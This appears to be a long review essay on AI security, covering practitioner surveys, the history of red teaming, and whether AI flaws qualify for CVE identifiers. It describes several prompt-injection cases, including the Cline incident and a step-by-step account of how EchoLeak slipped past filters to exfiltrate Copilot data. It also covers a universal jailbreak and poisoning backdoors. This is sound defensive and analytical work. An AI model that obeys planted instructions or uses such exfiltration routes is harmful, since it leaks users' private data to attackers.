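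One security analyst called the research futuristic and said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box." When asked which attack on machine learning would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples. But 52% of the papers in the later review were about evasion, the type of attack that uses adversarial examples.

Many security analysts also wrongly assumed that popular machine learning libraries from companies such as Google and Facebook already resisted these attacks. That assumption would have been reasonable for an ordinary software library from a large company. Of the 28 organisations in the sample, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, and none were startups, so the sample may overstate how much the average company knew.

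For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European firms with fewer than 200 employees and asked them to draw their systems and mark possible attacks. Seven doubted that anyone would have the motive or ability to attack their models. Four thought somebody else was responsible, such as a client or another team.

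Many of the 15 practitioners interviewed confused attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. One took "backdoor" to mean a malicious software module, whereas machine learning researchers use the word for a hidden pattern, learned in training, that makes a model give a chosen answer. Others protected their models by retraining them often or having people check the data, but did so to improve accuracy and didn't think of it as security. Eleven described a whole sequence of processing steps, whereas researchers tend to study one model by itself. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common these misunderstandings are.

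### How well did research attacks fit real systems?

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the mismatch directly in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could see and change in their systems, and 201 answered every question. Only 4.1% reported the access that a white-box evasion attack needs, while 34.6% reported the access needed for black-box evasion.

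The team also compared the number of queries that companies allowed with the number that published black-box attacks needed:

| Queries | Published attacks that need this many | Practitioners whose systems allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

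The other 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues point out that most research falls in the range that companies allow least often. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. It would fit the query limits of about 24% of the practitioners, and reducing it to 100 queries would raise that share by only about 5 percentage points. Attacks that need only a few queries would be a greater advance, because they could also work on many of the systems that allow fewer than 100.

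Poisoning research had a similar problem. Of 16 papers that the team took from an earlier review, 13 assumed the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of the practitioners got that much of their training data from public sources, where a stranger might tamper with it.

Even so, the survey found some systems that met the conditions for each of the six types of attack it covered. Practitioners could report only the routes they knew about, so the real exposure could be greater. The low figure for white-box access is also not a reason to reject white-box tests, which are meant to cover the worst case.

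### Security researchers and machine learning

Security researchers made mistakes of their own when they used machine learning. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why hardly anyone used it to detect intruders on real networks, despite many papers proposing to do so. They argued that machine learning is best at recognising things similar to its training examples, but most of these detectors were meant to learn what normal traffic looks like and detect attacks that nobody had seen before. Normal traffic also varies so much that unusual traffic is often harmless.

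Errors also do more harm in security than in many other uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, whereas every false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Suppose a network carries a million connections a day and ten of them are attacks. A paper could truthfully report 99.9% accuracy for a detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, but that detector would raise about 1,010 alarms a day, and 99% of them would be false.

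Daniel Arp and colleagues found in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022) that such problems persisted. They checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. In one demonstration, a detector of Android malware seemed accurate partly because the harmless apps came mostly from Google's app store and the malware came from elsewhere, so the store's web address became one of the strongest signs that an app was harmless. In another, a simple rule based on counting network packets did at least as well as a published neural network.

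More than half of the 30 papers also had a threat model that was at least partly unsuitable, for example because it ignored attackers who would adapt to the detector. Evidently, security researchers did not always think about the attacker when they used machine learning.

### Testing the explanations

There are two things to explain: why researchers studied unrealistic attackers, and why companies made so little use of the research.

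The evidence is mostly against the idea that separate conferences kept attack research on machine learning apart from security practice. All 88 papers in the review by Apruzzese and colleagues appeared at security conferences, yet most of them attacked neural networks that classify images. The review did not cover machine learning conferences, where papers may have been even further from practice.

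Evtimov and colleagues put more of the blame on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare results. A benchmark fixes the attacker's abilities in advance, while real attackers change their methods. About 80% of the 88 papers used benchmarks, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that researchers chose their problems because benchmark results are easier to publish. Apruzzese and colleagues also complain that reviewers may reject a defence because it assumes an attacker without perfect knowledge, but they don't say how often this happens. Publishing incentives plausibly played a role, but this remains conjecture.

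There is more direct evidence for company secrecy as a cause. Bieringer and colleagues tried to arrange interviews at two large multinationals, and both refused after an internal risk assessment. Without access, an academic can hardly build a realistic copy of Facebook's four layers. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because researchers can estimate an attacker's costs without a company's permission, and many of the 88 papers didn't mention costs.

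People in the two fields are trained differently, but the effect of this is less clear. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Of these, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, but only 34.5% reported knowledge of security. People who knew about attacks on machine learning were more worried about them. But in the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between knowledge of security and how much access a company gave to outsiders. They ran 56 comparisons and set a strict threshold to avoid chance findings, so they could have missed a weak link. Training may well change what people worry about without changing how exposed their systems are, since access often depends on what the product is for.

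Kakkad and colleagues report that people with a background in security are more concerned about attacks on machine learning, which would support the training explanation. Their evidence is very thin. It comes from 12 people, and the question they used to measure concern, as printed in their appendix, asks whether machine learning is essential to modern computing, which someone can agree with without worrying about security.

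The way companies organise their work helps to explain why they rarely adopted defences. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed practitioners and identified three obstacles: employers gave them little motivation or teaching on the subject, they couldn't assess the risk properly, and company structures and goals favoured other work. The participant who told Bieringer and colleagues that security was a concern for "other teams" fits this account. But at some of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues visited, the same person built the models and looked after security. Company structure also can't explain why academics preferred to study small changes to pictures.

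Many companies also had good reason to set this research aside, because other attacks were more urgent. In July 2022 Joshua Saxe, chief scientist at Sophos AI, wrote on Twitter that adversarial examples were not a first priority for his team at the security company. His colleague Konstantin Berlin argued that an attacker needs little effort to find an altered file that fools a detector, but much more to build a tool that keeps producing varied files with no common feature for defenders to recognise. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale.

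Battista Biggio, who did early work on evading malware detectors, answered that his group had never tried to get past a complete commercial product. It wanted to show that certain detectors, which apply neural networks to a file's raw bytes, were insecure and needed improvement. Apruzzese and colleagues thought both sides had a point, because Sophos was thinking about attacks on thousands of customers, while many research papers assume an attacker who works quietly on one target.

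### Attackers who have not appeared yet

Researchers can also reply that a field that studies only past attacks will always produce its defences late. A company may use a model for years, and a defence that takes five years to develop is of little use if work starts after the first theft. Cryptographers reason similarly when they assume an attacker stronger than any yet encountered.

The difficulty is that almost any attack might appear one day. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. Nothing in their evidence from that year suggests a share close to this. But the 2022 survey of 139 practitioners did find real cases of both evasion and poisoning. One person whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed had also seen plenty of semi-automated fraud that exploited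 gaps in AI systems, by criminals who had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning.

Indirect prompt injection is a better test of the argument, because Kai Greshake and colleagues described it in February 2023, before it was much use to criminals. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research manuscripts with hidden instructions, some in white text, for AI reviewers to give a favourable opinion. The academics responsible wanted good reviews and needed no technical skill.

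A more serious case followed in February 2026 at Cline, which makes a coding agent. Cline used an AI assistant to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on its public code site. The security researcher Adnan Khan publicly described how an instruction in a report's title could make the assistant run commands. An attacker could then exploit an ordinary weakness in Cline's build system to steal the credentials for releasing new versions. About a week later, somebody used stolen credentials to release an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. It was downloaded roughly 4,000 times in the approximately eight hours it was available. Khan said the attacker had found a test of the method in one of Khan's own repositories and used it against Cline.

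The incident supports the case for studying attacks early, since the basic method had been public for three years and Cline could have planned for it. It gives less support to the model of the attacker that most earlier research assumed. Whoever stole the credentials needed a sentence in English and a flaw in some build software, not a gradient or a perturbation budget. If Khan's account is right, publishing the research also made the attack easier, a drawback that people who argue for studying attacks early tend to leave out. A single incident can't show how common such attacks are.

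The difference since the Twitter exchange was probably the attacker's reward. Fooling an image classifier gives an attacker a wrong label, which is valuable only in a few cases, such as getting a phishing page past a filter. Hijacking an agent lets the attacker use whatever permissions the agent has, and at Cline those were enough to reach the software on other people's computers.

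## What changed when red teaming moved from computer security to AI?

A red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses for the defender. At Cline, a red team would ideally have found both the AI assistant that followed instructions from strangers and the flaw in the build system, and noticed that an attacker could combine the two. In AI, however, "red teaming" has since 2022 mostly meant typing prompts into a model to see whether it produces something harmful. Such a test could have exposed the problem with the assistant but not the build flaw.

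### From war games to tiger teams

The "red" in red teaming comes from Kriegsspiel, a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. American planners used the same colours in their Cold War simulations of the 1960s, where a red team made the Soviet Union's moves. The term was also used more loosely, as when Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, set up a red team and a blue team to examine which company should get a contract for an experimental aircraft.

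People who broke into computers on the US government's behalf first went by another name. "Tiger team" came from spaceflight, where a 1964 paper used it for specialists who hunt down every possible source of failure in part of a spacecraft. Those specialists had no opponent to imitate. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe how RAND staff tried to get around the controls of early time-sharing computers in the 1960s. Tiger teams of the kind Schell joined were at work by 1972. (Majumdar and colleagues date computer tiger teams to the 1990s, which is about twenty years too late.)

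Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* describes one of these early tests. In July 1971, teams from the US intelligence agencies began attacking a Defense Intelligence Agency system that ran on Honeywell's operating system. When they finished a year later, they could control the system from a remote terminal, and the agency never got it certified for users with different clearances.

The System Development Corporation, which tested its clients' operating systems, turned this work into a procedure called the flaw hypothesis method. Testers study how a system works, list the flaws its design might have, check the most likely ones, and look for other flaws of the same type as those they confirm. Students who applied the method to the Michigan Terminal System, a university time-sharing system, wrote up every suspected flaw, including those they didn't confirm. Anyone who continued the work could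 see which areas the students had already covered.

Later exercises also tested the defenders. In June 1997 the National Security Agency played the red team in Eligible Receiver, a five-day exercise that the Defense Department ran without warning its own staff. Surprise is still one of the main differences between a red team engagement and a penetration test, in which testers look for holes in a system, usually with the staff's knowledge.

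### A security engagement, step by step

A red team engagement tests whether a particular kind of attacker could reach a particular goal, and whether anyone would notice. Suppose a company has given its staff the email assistant and hires a red team to learn whether a competitor could steal the profit forecast. An invented but fairly ordinary engagement might run like this:

1. The company and the team agree on the scope and the rules of engagement. The team may attack the assistant, the office network and staff accounts, but it must leave the payroll system alone and take only a dummy forecast. The rules also name the few managers who know about the test, and they protect the testers from legal action if they stay within bounds.
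2. The team picks an adversary to imitate. A competitor has money and patience but can't afford to get caught, so the team avoids anything noisy. For realistic methods it consults ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what real intruders have done at each stage of an attack.
3. During reconnaissance, the team learns from a job advertisement which assistant the company uses, and from a social media profile who its outside accountant is.
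4. The team tries to exploit what it has found. It sends an email in the accountant's name with a planted instruction. The model obeys, but a monitor blocks the outgoing message. The team then tricks an employee into giving up a password and finds a folder of the assistant's logs that anyone on the staff can open. The logs contain the full text of every prompt, including the forecast.
5. The team writes a report that the company can act on. It sets out the route in order, lists which alarms went off and who responded, and recommends closing the log folder before anything else.

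In this case, a folder with the wrong permissions mattered more than the model's tendency to follow planted instructions. Someone who tested only the model would have measured an attack success rate but missed the folder.

Red-team engagements in computer security can take months. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, spent about eight months in 2023 assessing one large federal organisation. Its team began by imitating a sophisticated nation-state attacker, and spent three of the eight months working with the organisation's technical staff. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes another engagement, which an operator of critical infrastructure had requested. The two sides agreed on the outline in advance, and the engagement lasted about three months. It produced basic advice to remove default passwords and require a second proof of identity from users with special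 privileges.

### Prompts by hand, by crowd and by model

Some AI red teams are older than the current chatbots. Microsoft set one up in 2018, and it at first looked for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool classifiers. Two 2022 papers from AI labs did much to give "red teaming" its later meaning.

In the first, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, had a language model write test questions for a chatbot based on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The attacking model wrote half a million questions, far more than a few people could have tried by hand, and a classifier marked 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. But Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that such classifiers learn from existing collections of abusive conversations, which cover only certain types of offence.

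Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowdworkers to get harmful replies out of several models, and published all 38,961 attempts. The attempts varied in more ways than a classifier would recognise, but the crowdworkers were under time pressure. Some kept returning to subjects where harmful replies were easy to get, so harder subjects may have had hardly any testing.

In both exercises, the attacker was anyone who could type to the model, and the failure was text the model produced. Testers had no network to enter and no particular criminal to imitate. This approach made sense for a developer preparing to release a chatbot, because users would soon be typing much the same things.

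AI red teaming became a public event in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. The White House co-hosted a competition in which thousands of people signed up to test eight language models from different companies. Contestants attempted tasks such as getting a model to give a confident wrong answer to a sum or reveal a fake credit card number. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, a commentary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, welcomed the event as public education but compared it to stress testing software rather than breaking into it. It also noted that prompting can't test the many AI systems that don't take text.

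Two months later, President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times. Its definition covered security vulnerabilities, discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse, but did not specify who should do the testing or what should happen to the results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Feffer and colleagues thought that a term this broad could calm regulators without making anyone safer, and warned that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk would "verge on security theater". They had examined six exercises: five on GPT-4, Bing Chat, Gopher and two versions of Claude, and one at DEF CON. All six found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release a model. Only three made examples of the harmful output public, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. Still, every exercise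 revealed something that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, which is a fairly strong argument for red teaming.

The same team surveyed 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaks. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that hardly anyone would defend, such as leaking private data. Another 14 covered both, and two covered neither. In computer security, testers rarely have to argue about whether something like a stolen password is harmful.

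DEF CON's organisers tightened the rules in 2024. Contestants tested a single model and had to show that it departed from its model card, the developer's own description of how it should behave. One bad reply was no longer enough; according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), contestants had to prove their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad output.

That rule exists because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that gets a bad reply on the first try might do so every time, or only 5% of the time, since even at that rate one tester in 20 would get a bad reply on the first try. If the tester repeats the prompt 100 times and gets 30 bad replies, the true rate is probably between about 20% and 40%. Software can automate the repetition, but a team of judges still spent the whole weekend reading the reports to decide what counted as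 a flaw.

### What developers' red teams do now

The largest developers test more than prompts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Microsoft for both security flaws and harmful chatbot responses. In one case, the team attacked a video-processing application without needing a clever prompt, because it contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, with a known flaw that lets an attacker make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf. In another, the team examined how a chatbot responds to a user in distress.

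Google and NVIDIA already described similarly broad red teams in 2023. Google's list of attacks included stealing a model and planting a backdoor in one, and NVIDIA's staff also talked through hypothetical incidents. Smaller companies may not have the staff for red teams this broad.

By 2026 the leading laboratories had added attack programs that learn from their failures, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, and outside firms that test models before release. Red teams could also use evidence about real criminals to choose which attackers to imitate. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their owners' actions to entries in the ATT&CK catalogue. Together, the owners had used AI for all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, from reconnaissance to final damage.

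### Ninety-nine AI papers and sixty-nine security papers

In 2025 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a review called *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* It compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on red teaming in computer security. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) sorted both sets by the stages of an engagement that each paper mentioned.

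All 99 AI papers reported exploiting an AI component. None reported agreeing on scope and rules beforehand, scanning a system, analysing it for vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. The security papers covered the stages of an engagement much better, but none reported exploiting an AI component. On this evidence, a product like the email assistant could go through both kinds of test without anyone checking how a planted instruction combines with a badly protected folder.

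The security company Adversa AI, which sells AI red teaming, gives more detailed figures in *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*. According to this summary, 93 of the 99 AI papers studied only direct prompt attacks, and eight reported disclosing what they found to those responsible. The summary also gives the share of jailbreak attacks as 85%, which doesn't obviously agree with 93 out of 99, so these numbers are best taken as rough.

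The comparison is a good guide to what the two research communities write about, but published papers don't fully represent what practitioners do. A company that pays for a red team engagement rarely lets the team publish it. Someone who invents a jailbreak and tries it on a model from the internet has no client to agree a scope with, so the resulting paper is more like a description of a new attack technique than a report on one organization's defenses. Microsoft's team was doing combined work of a kind missing from both sets of papers. Readers therefore can't learn from the review how many companies leave the gap open.

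### Should AI red teaming be part of computer security?

Sinha and colleagues think AI red teaming should be treated as a specialised form of red teaming in computer security. Six of the seven also worked on the review, so the position and the evidence for it come largely from the same people. They argue mainly that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through a model or a password, so a team that tests only one of these is not imitating an attacker. Testing the model alone also would not reveal when individually safe parts are dangerous in combination, or when a sound design makes an unreliable part harmless.

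They also complain that many jailbreak studies never identify an attacker. If a web search returns the same forbidden instructions, a better jailbreak makes little difference to a criminal. In a security engagement, testers would have considered this in the second step, before writing any prompts. AI testers would also gain better tools, since most of theirs are research programs that don't cover the software around the model. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* lists 18 tools that can test a model directly and five that only assist testers, such as by generating prompts.

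Sinha and colleagues answer the objection that AI is too different by arguing that people could have said the same about the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices, all of which security red teams learned to handle. Other technologies also have flaws without a fix. Nobody has fully repaired Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, or replaced the insecure protocol that directs traffic between internet networks. Engineers block the known attacks and add more layers of defence.

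Others argue that AI red teaming differs from security testing, starting with what is tested. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming* contrasts the networks and infrastructure that security tests usually examine with a model's behaviour and decisions. The Cipher Brief's *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy* calls traditional red teaming "not adequate for AI" because AI requires other skills and a broader idea of failure. After the 2024 conference, CSET likewise described prompting a model and attacking its software as separate tests that need different expertise and can't replace each other.

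This argument is strongest when the harm is bad advice. A pharmacy's chatbot might describe a dangerous dose of a certain painkiller as safe in one of every 200 conversations about the drug. Customers are allowed to ask the chatbot about doses and it is allowed to answer, so nobody has broken into a computer. A security team could complete all five steps of an engagement and truthfully report that the site was well protected.

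To find the fault, the team would need several things that it doesn't normally have:

- A pharmacist, because the wrong dose looks just as plausible as the right one.
- Examples of how customers really ask, including tired people, bad spellers and those who write in another language. The person to imitate here is the victim.
- Many more conversations, about 600 for a 95% chance of seeing a fault this rare even once.
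- A decision about how many wrong answers are too many, which no list of permitted actions can supply.

Whether a dose is wrong is a matter of fact, but testers may disagree about whether a reply from a chatbot that consoles lonely people did any harm.

Sinha and colleagues accept much of this. They advise security teams to bring in psychologists or sociologists to test for psychological harms, and chemists or virologists for weapons. They also want teams to limit how much disturbing material testers see and to offer them help afterwards, which network security testers have rarely needed. But hiring a pharmacist solves only part of the pharmacy's problem. Security red teaming centers on imitating an adversary, and the pharmacy's problem doesn't involve one, so it needs something closer to quality control.

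CISA's *AI Red Teaming* treats red teaming as one part of testing and evaluation, which software engineers have practised for more than four decades. On this view, the pharmacy could measure the chatbot's error rate with an ordinary test and reserve red teaming for deliberate abuse. That distinction would also help regulators. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) observes that people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe, which no red team can give. The workshop behind that commentary proposed testing the model with and without its safeguards to show what they contribute.

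Other critics think both sides define the system under test too narrowly. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), from the research institute Data & Society, calls on testers to examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it. To do this, Majumdar and colleagues would keep testing models with prompts but also have a red team question the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the pharmacy, the team would begin by asking whether dosage questions need a chatbot at all. Later it would check whether anyone reads the complaints and, when the chatbot closes, whether customers' conversations remain in a backup. What the team learns about the system would guide the choice of prompts, and a bad reply would lead the team to re-examine the design.

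This is closer to McNamara's use of a red team than to a break-in, and it could catch mistakes that are expensive to correct after release. But the team's remit is so wide that it would be hard to know when the work was finished, whereas a security engagement has an agreed scope and end date. Majumdar and colleagues caution that security methods may not carry over to systems whose behaviour is partly random and depends on the people around them. They did not test their plan on a real product, and Sinha and colleagues did not compare a mixed team with two separate ones. Even without that evidence, the case for a mixed team is strong for the email assistant, where a stranger wants the forecast and will use whichever route works. The case is much weaker for the pharmacy, although its managers could still borrow the practice of ending every test with a report that names who must fix what.

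## Can a flaw in an AI model be recorded as a CVE?

Companies that use the same product need a shared name for each flaw in it, so that they can tell which flaw a report describes. For software, that name is usually a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2025-32711. The CVE rules do not exclude AI, and many AI products have flaws with identifiers, but these are mostly flaws in the software around a model. Whether a flaw in the model itself can qualify for an identifier is still disputed, and the company that made the model usually decides first.

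### One name for each flaw

In January 1999, David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, told a workshop at Purdue University that every security tool and database had its own names for flaws. For example, a sample program called phf, which came with some web servers, let strangers run commands on the server. One public advisory listed the flaw as CA-96.06, while a commercial scanner used "http-cgi-phf". A company that ran two scanners could not easily tell whether they had found one flaw or two. Mann and Christey proposed a list that would do little more than give each flaw a number and a short description. MITRE published the first 321 entries that September, and the phf flaw became CVE-1999-0067.

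By April 2026 the CVE list had grown to about 327,000 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). It is still mainly a system for naming vulnerabilities. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a record shows that a vulnerability exists but not whether a given organisation should fix it first.

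MITRE now leaves most of the numbering to others. More than 530 organisations are CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), each with a stated scope, which for a software company is usually its own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a flaw gets its identifier roughly like this:

1. The finder contacts the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the product's maker.
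2. That CNA decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, assigns an identifier.
3. If the flaw is already public and the CNA declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation, known as a Root, makes the decision. If it finds a vulnerability, it has another CNA assign the identifier within a further 72 hours.
4. The CNA publishes a record with at least one product that is or may be affected, the type of weakness, a description and a link to public information.

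The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also mentions conditions that allow the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", and much of the argument about AI is over how broadly to read that phrase.

### Deadlines, scores and rewards

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is one of several practices that developed around the CVE list. The finder reports a flaw privately and gives the maker time to fix it before going public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days a familiar deadline from 2014 onwards. The CVE Program sets no deadline of its own. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* cut the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws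 and 45 for the rest. A shorter deadline puts more pressure on the maker but can leave users exposed if the fix is late.

Most records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated from factors such as whether an attacker needs an account. The scores are less exact than they look. A prompt injection flaw from November 2026 in DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI tool, scores 5.3 under version 4 of the scoring system, 6.3 under version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 2. NIST's National Vulnerability Database used to add scores and lists of affected products to nearly every record. In April 2026, NIST began doing this only for priority cases, such as flaws that attackers are known to exploit and software that the US government uses. Users of obscure AI tools therefore depend more on what the CNA wrote.

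Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports.

The CVE system works best for a flaw in a named product that affects some versions but not others, can be reproduced by anyone who follows the finder's steps, and can be patched. Under the rules, only the named product is compulsory. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can identify the affected product by dates instead of version numbers, needs only reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, and should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists.

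### Three flaws

Many developers share models as files in Python's pickle format, which stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call almost any function, so an attacker can upload a model with a hidden command that runs as soon as someone loads the file. PyTorch, a popular machine learning framework, offered a setting that was supposed to load only the model's numbers. In April 2025, its maintainers disclosed that a specially made file could run commands even with that setting on. The flaw is recorded as CVE-2025-32434. It affects versions up to 2.5.1 and is fixed in version 2.6.0.

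All four assumptions hold in the PyTorch case. The CVE identifier applies to PyTorch, not to any malicious file, because the rules forbid CNAs from treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. The case would have been weaker if PyTorch had offered only a loader with a prominent warning, since a CNA may decide that a well-documented and widely known default is not a vulnerability.

**EchoLeak.** Researchers at the company Aim Security reported this flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2025. Copilot answers questions by searching the user's emails and documents and putting the relevant passages into a model's prompt. The attack took four steps:

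1. The attacker sends the victim an email that covers many ordinary workplace subjects, so that Copilot's search is likely to select it later. Its planted instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient, which gets them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.
2. The victim asks Copilot about one of those subjects. The prompt now contains both the attacker's text and the victim's private information.
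3. The model follows the planted text and writes the most sensitive information it can find into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but it misses links in a less common notation.
4. The victim's browser fetches the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved addresses, but one of these is a Microsoft service that will fetch an outside address on request. The information reaches the attacker's server without the victim clicking on anything.

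Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 and the identifier CVE-2025-32711. It fixed the problem on its own servers about five months after the report and said no customer had suffered an attack.

The EchoLeak record names a product but no version numbers that a customer could check, because everyone uses the copy on Microsoft's servers. The CVE rules allow for this with a tag for products offered only as hosted services. Part of EchoLeak was also fixable, since closing the image route would stop this theft even if the model got no better at recognising hostile emails. The record therefore covers one way of getting data out of Copilot, but not the model's general tendency to obey planted text, which nobody knows how to remove completely.

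In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published a jailbreak method that works on many models. It finds strings of odd characters that make a model comply with a harmful request. They developed the strings on open models and then tried them on commercial ones. The success rate was as high as 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

| Assumption | PyTorch flaw | EchoLeak | Shared jailbreak |
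|---|---|---|---|
| A product | One framework | One hosted service | Models from competing companies |
| Affected versions | Up to 2.5.1 | No version for customers to check | Hard to pin down when developers update hosted models |
| A reproducible defect | Yes | Yes, though the model's wording varies | Anywhere from 2% to 84% of attempts |
| Someone who can fix it | PyTorch's maintainers | Microsoft | Each developer separately, and only in part |

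The CVE rules set no minimum success rate for listing a product as affected. If a string works on Claude 2 about once in 50 attempts, whoever fills in the record has to decide whether Claude 2 counts as affected.

Under the rules, when several products have the same flaw, they share one identifier if they share the vulnerable code, and otherwise each should get its own. Copies of one open model would presumably share an identifier. Models that different companies trained separately would each need their own, so a single string of characters could end up with a dozen identifiers. Mann and Christey had wanted to get rid of that kind of duplication.

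A more basic difficulty is that a person who gets bomb-making instructions from a chatbot has not read anyone's files or damaged anyone's data. If refusal counts as a security property, as Qi and colleagues argue, removing it violates an implicit security policy. But under the August 2026 rules, CNAs are not to count bypassing "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. A developer could easily describe its refusal training and filters as imperfect mitigations, though a critic could answer that an 84% attack success rate makes them fundamentally ineffective.

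The CVE rules do not settle this. They forbid a CNA from refusing an identifier solely because the product uses AI, and advise it to assign one if it cannot reach a clear decision. They also advise other CNAs to agree when a supplier says its product has a vulnerability, but give no matching advice for when a supplier denies having one.

### The software or the model?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that assigning a CVE to a model is nearly always a mistake. It proposes asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. Anyone with unlimited access to any model can try to copy it, extract training data or find inputs that mislead it,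 so a separate record for each model would only repeat weaknesses that all models share. NVIDIA attributes the fault to applications that give untrusted users too much access or fail to check their inputs.

NVIDIA allows one possible exception, a backdoor that an attacker plants by poisoning a model's training data. Such a backdoor is in a particular file, works reliably, and goes away when users replace the file with a clean one. The CVE rules could also cover this case, since they let CNAs treat a maliciously modified product as a vulnerability. NVIDIA would still prefer to handle most such cases by checking where models and data come from.

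NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the answer. It publishes models, and its approach would shift most CVE identifiers, and the embarrassment they cause, to application developers. But NVIDIA also makes software for running models, which would still receive identifiers, so its position is not purely self-serving.

The argument is convincing for flaws like EchoLeak, where the application decided what the model could read and where its output could go. It is less convincing when models differ a lot. If an update made a model ten times as likely to obey planted text, the problem would be specific to that version, and users could avoid it by going back to the previous one. That would meet NVIDIA's second condition, and application developers would want to know about it.

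Another CVE rule is relevant to the same dispute, although it is not specific to AI. When several applications are vulnerable because they rely on another product, each gets its own identifier if that product can be used securely, and they all share one if it cannot. CNAs have so far given prompt injection flaws in different applications separate identifiers, which fits the security engineer's view that a developer can use an unreliable model safely by limiting what it may do. This does not prove that CNAs hold that view, because they should also assign separate identifiers when they are unsure.

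OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, and its November 2025 policy excludes more than the rules require (OpenAI, 2025). The policy leaves out jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's output, and directs people to report them elsewhere. OpenAI also generally does not assign identifiers to flaws on its own servers. If ChatGPT had a flaw like EchoLeak, OpenAI could fix it without publishing a CVE record. Microsoft used to handle many cloud flaws that way, but announced in 2024 that it would issue identifiers for critical ones even when customers had nothing to install.

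OpenAI's approach spares security teams from reading about flaws they cannot do anything about. But a customer whose data may have leaked before the fix has good reason to check old logs, and needs to hear about the flaw to do so. The approach also makes companies hard to compare, because one that records its server flaws will appear to have more of them. The word "generally" allows OpenAI to make exceptions, and if a flaw becomes public, a Root can overrule a refusal to record it.

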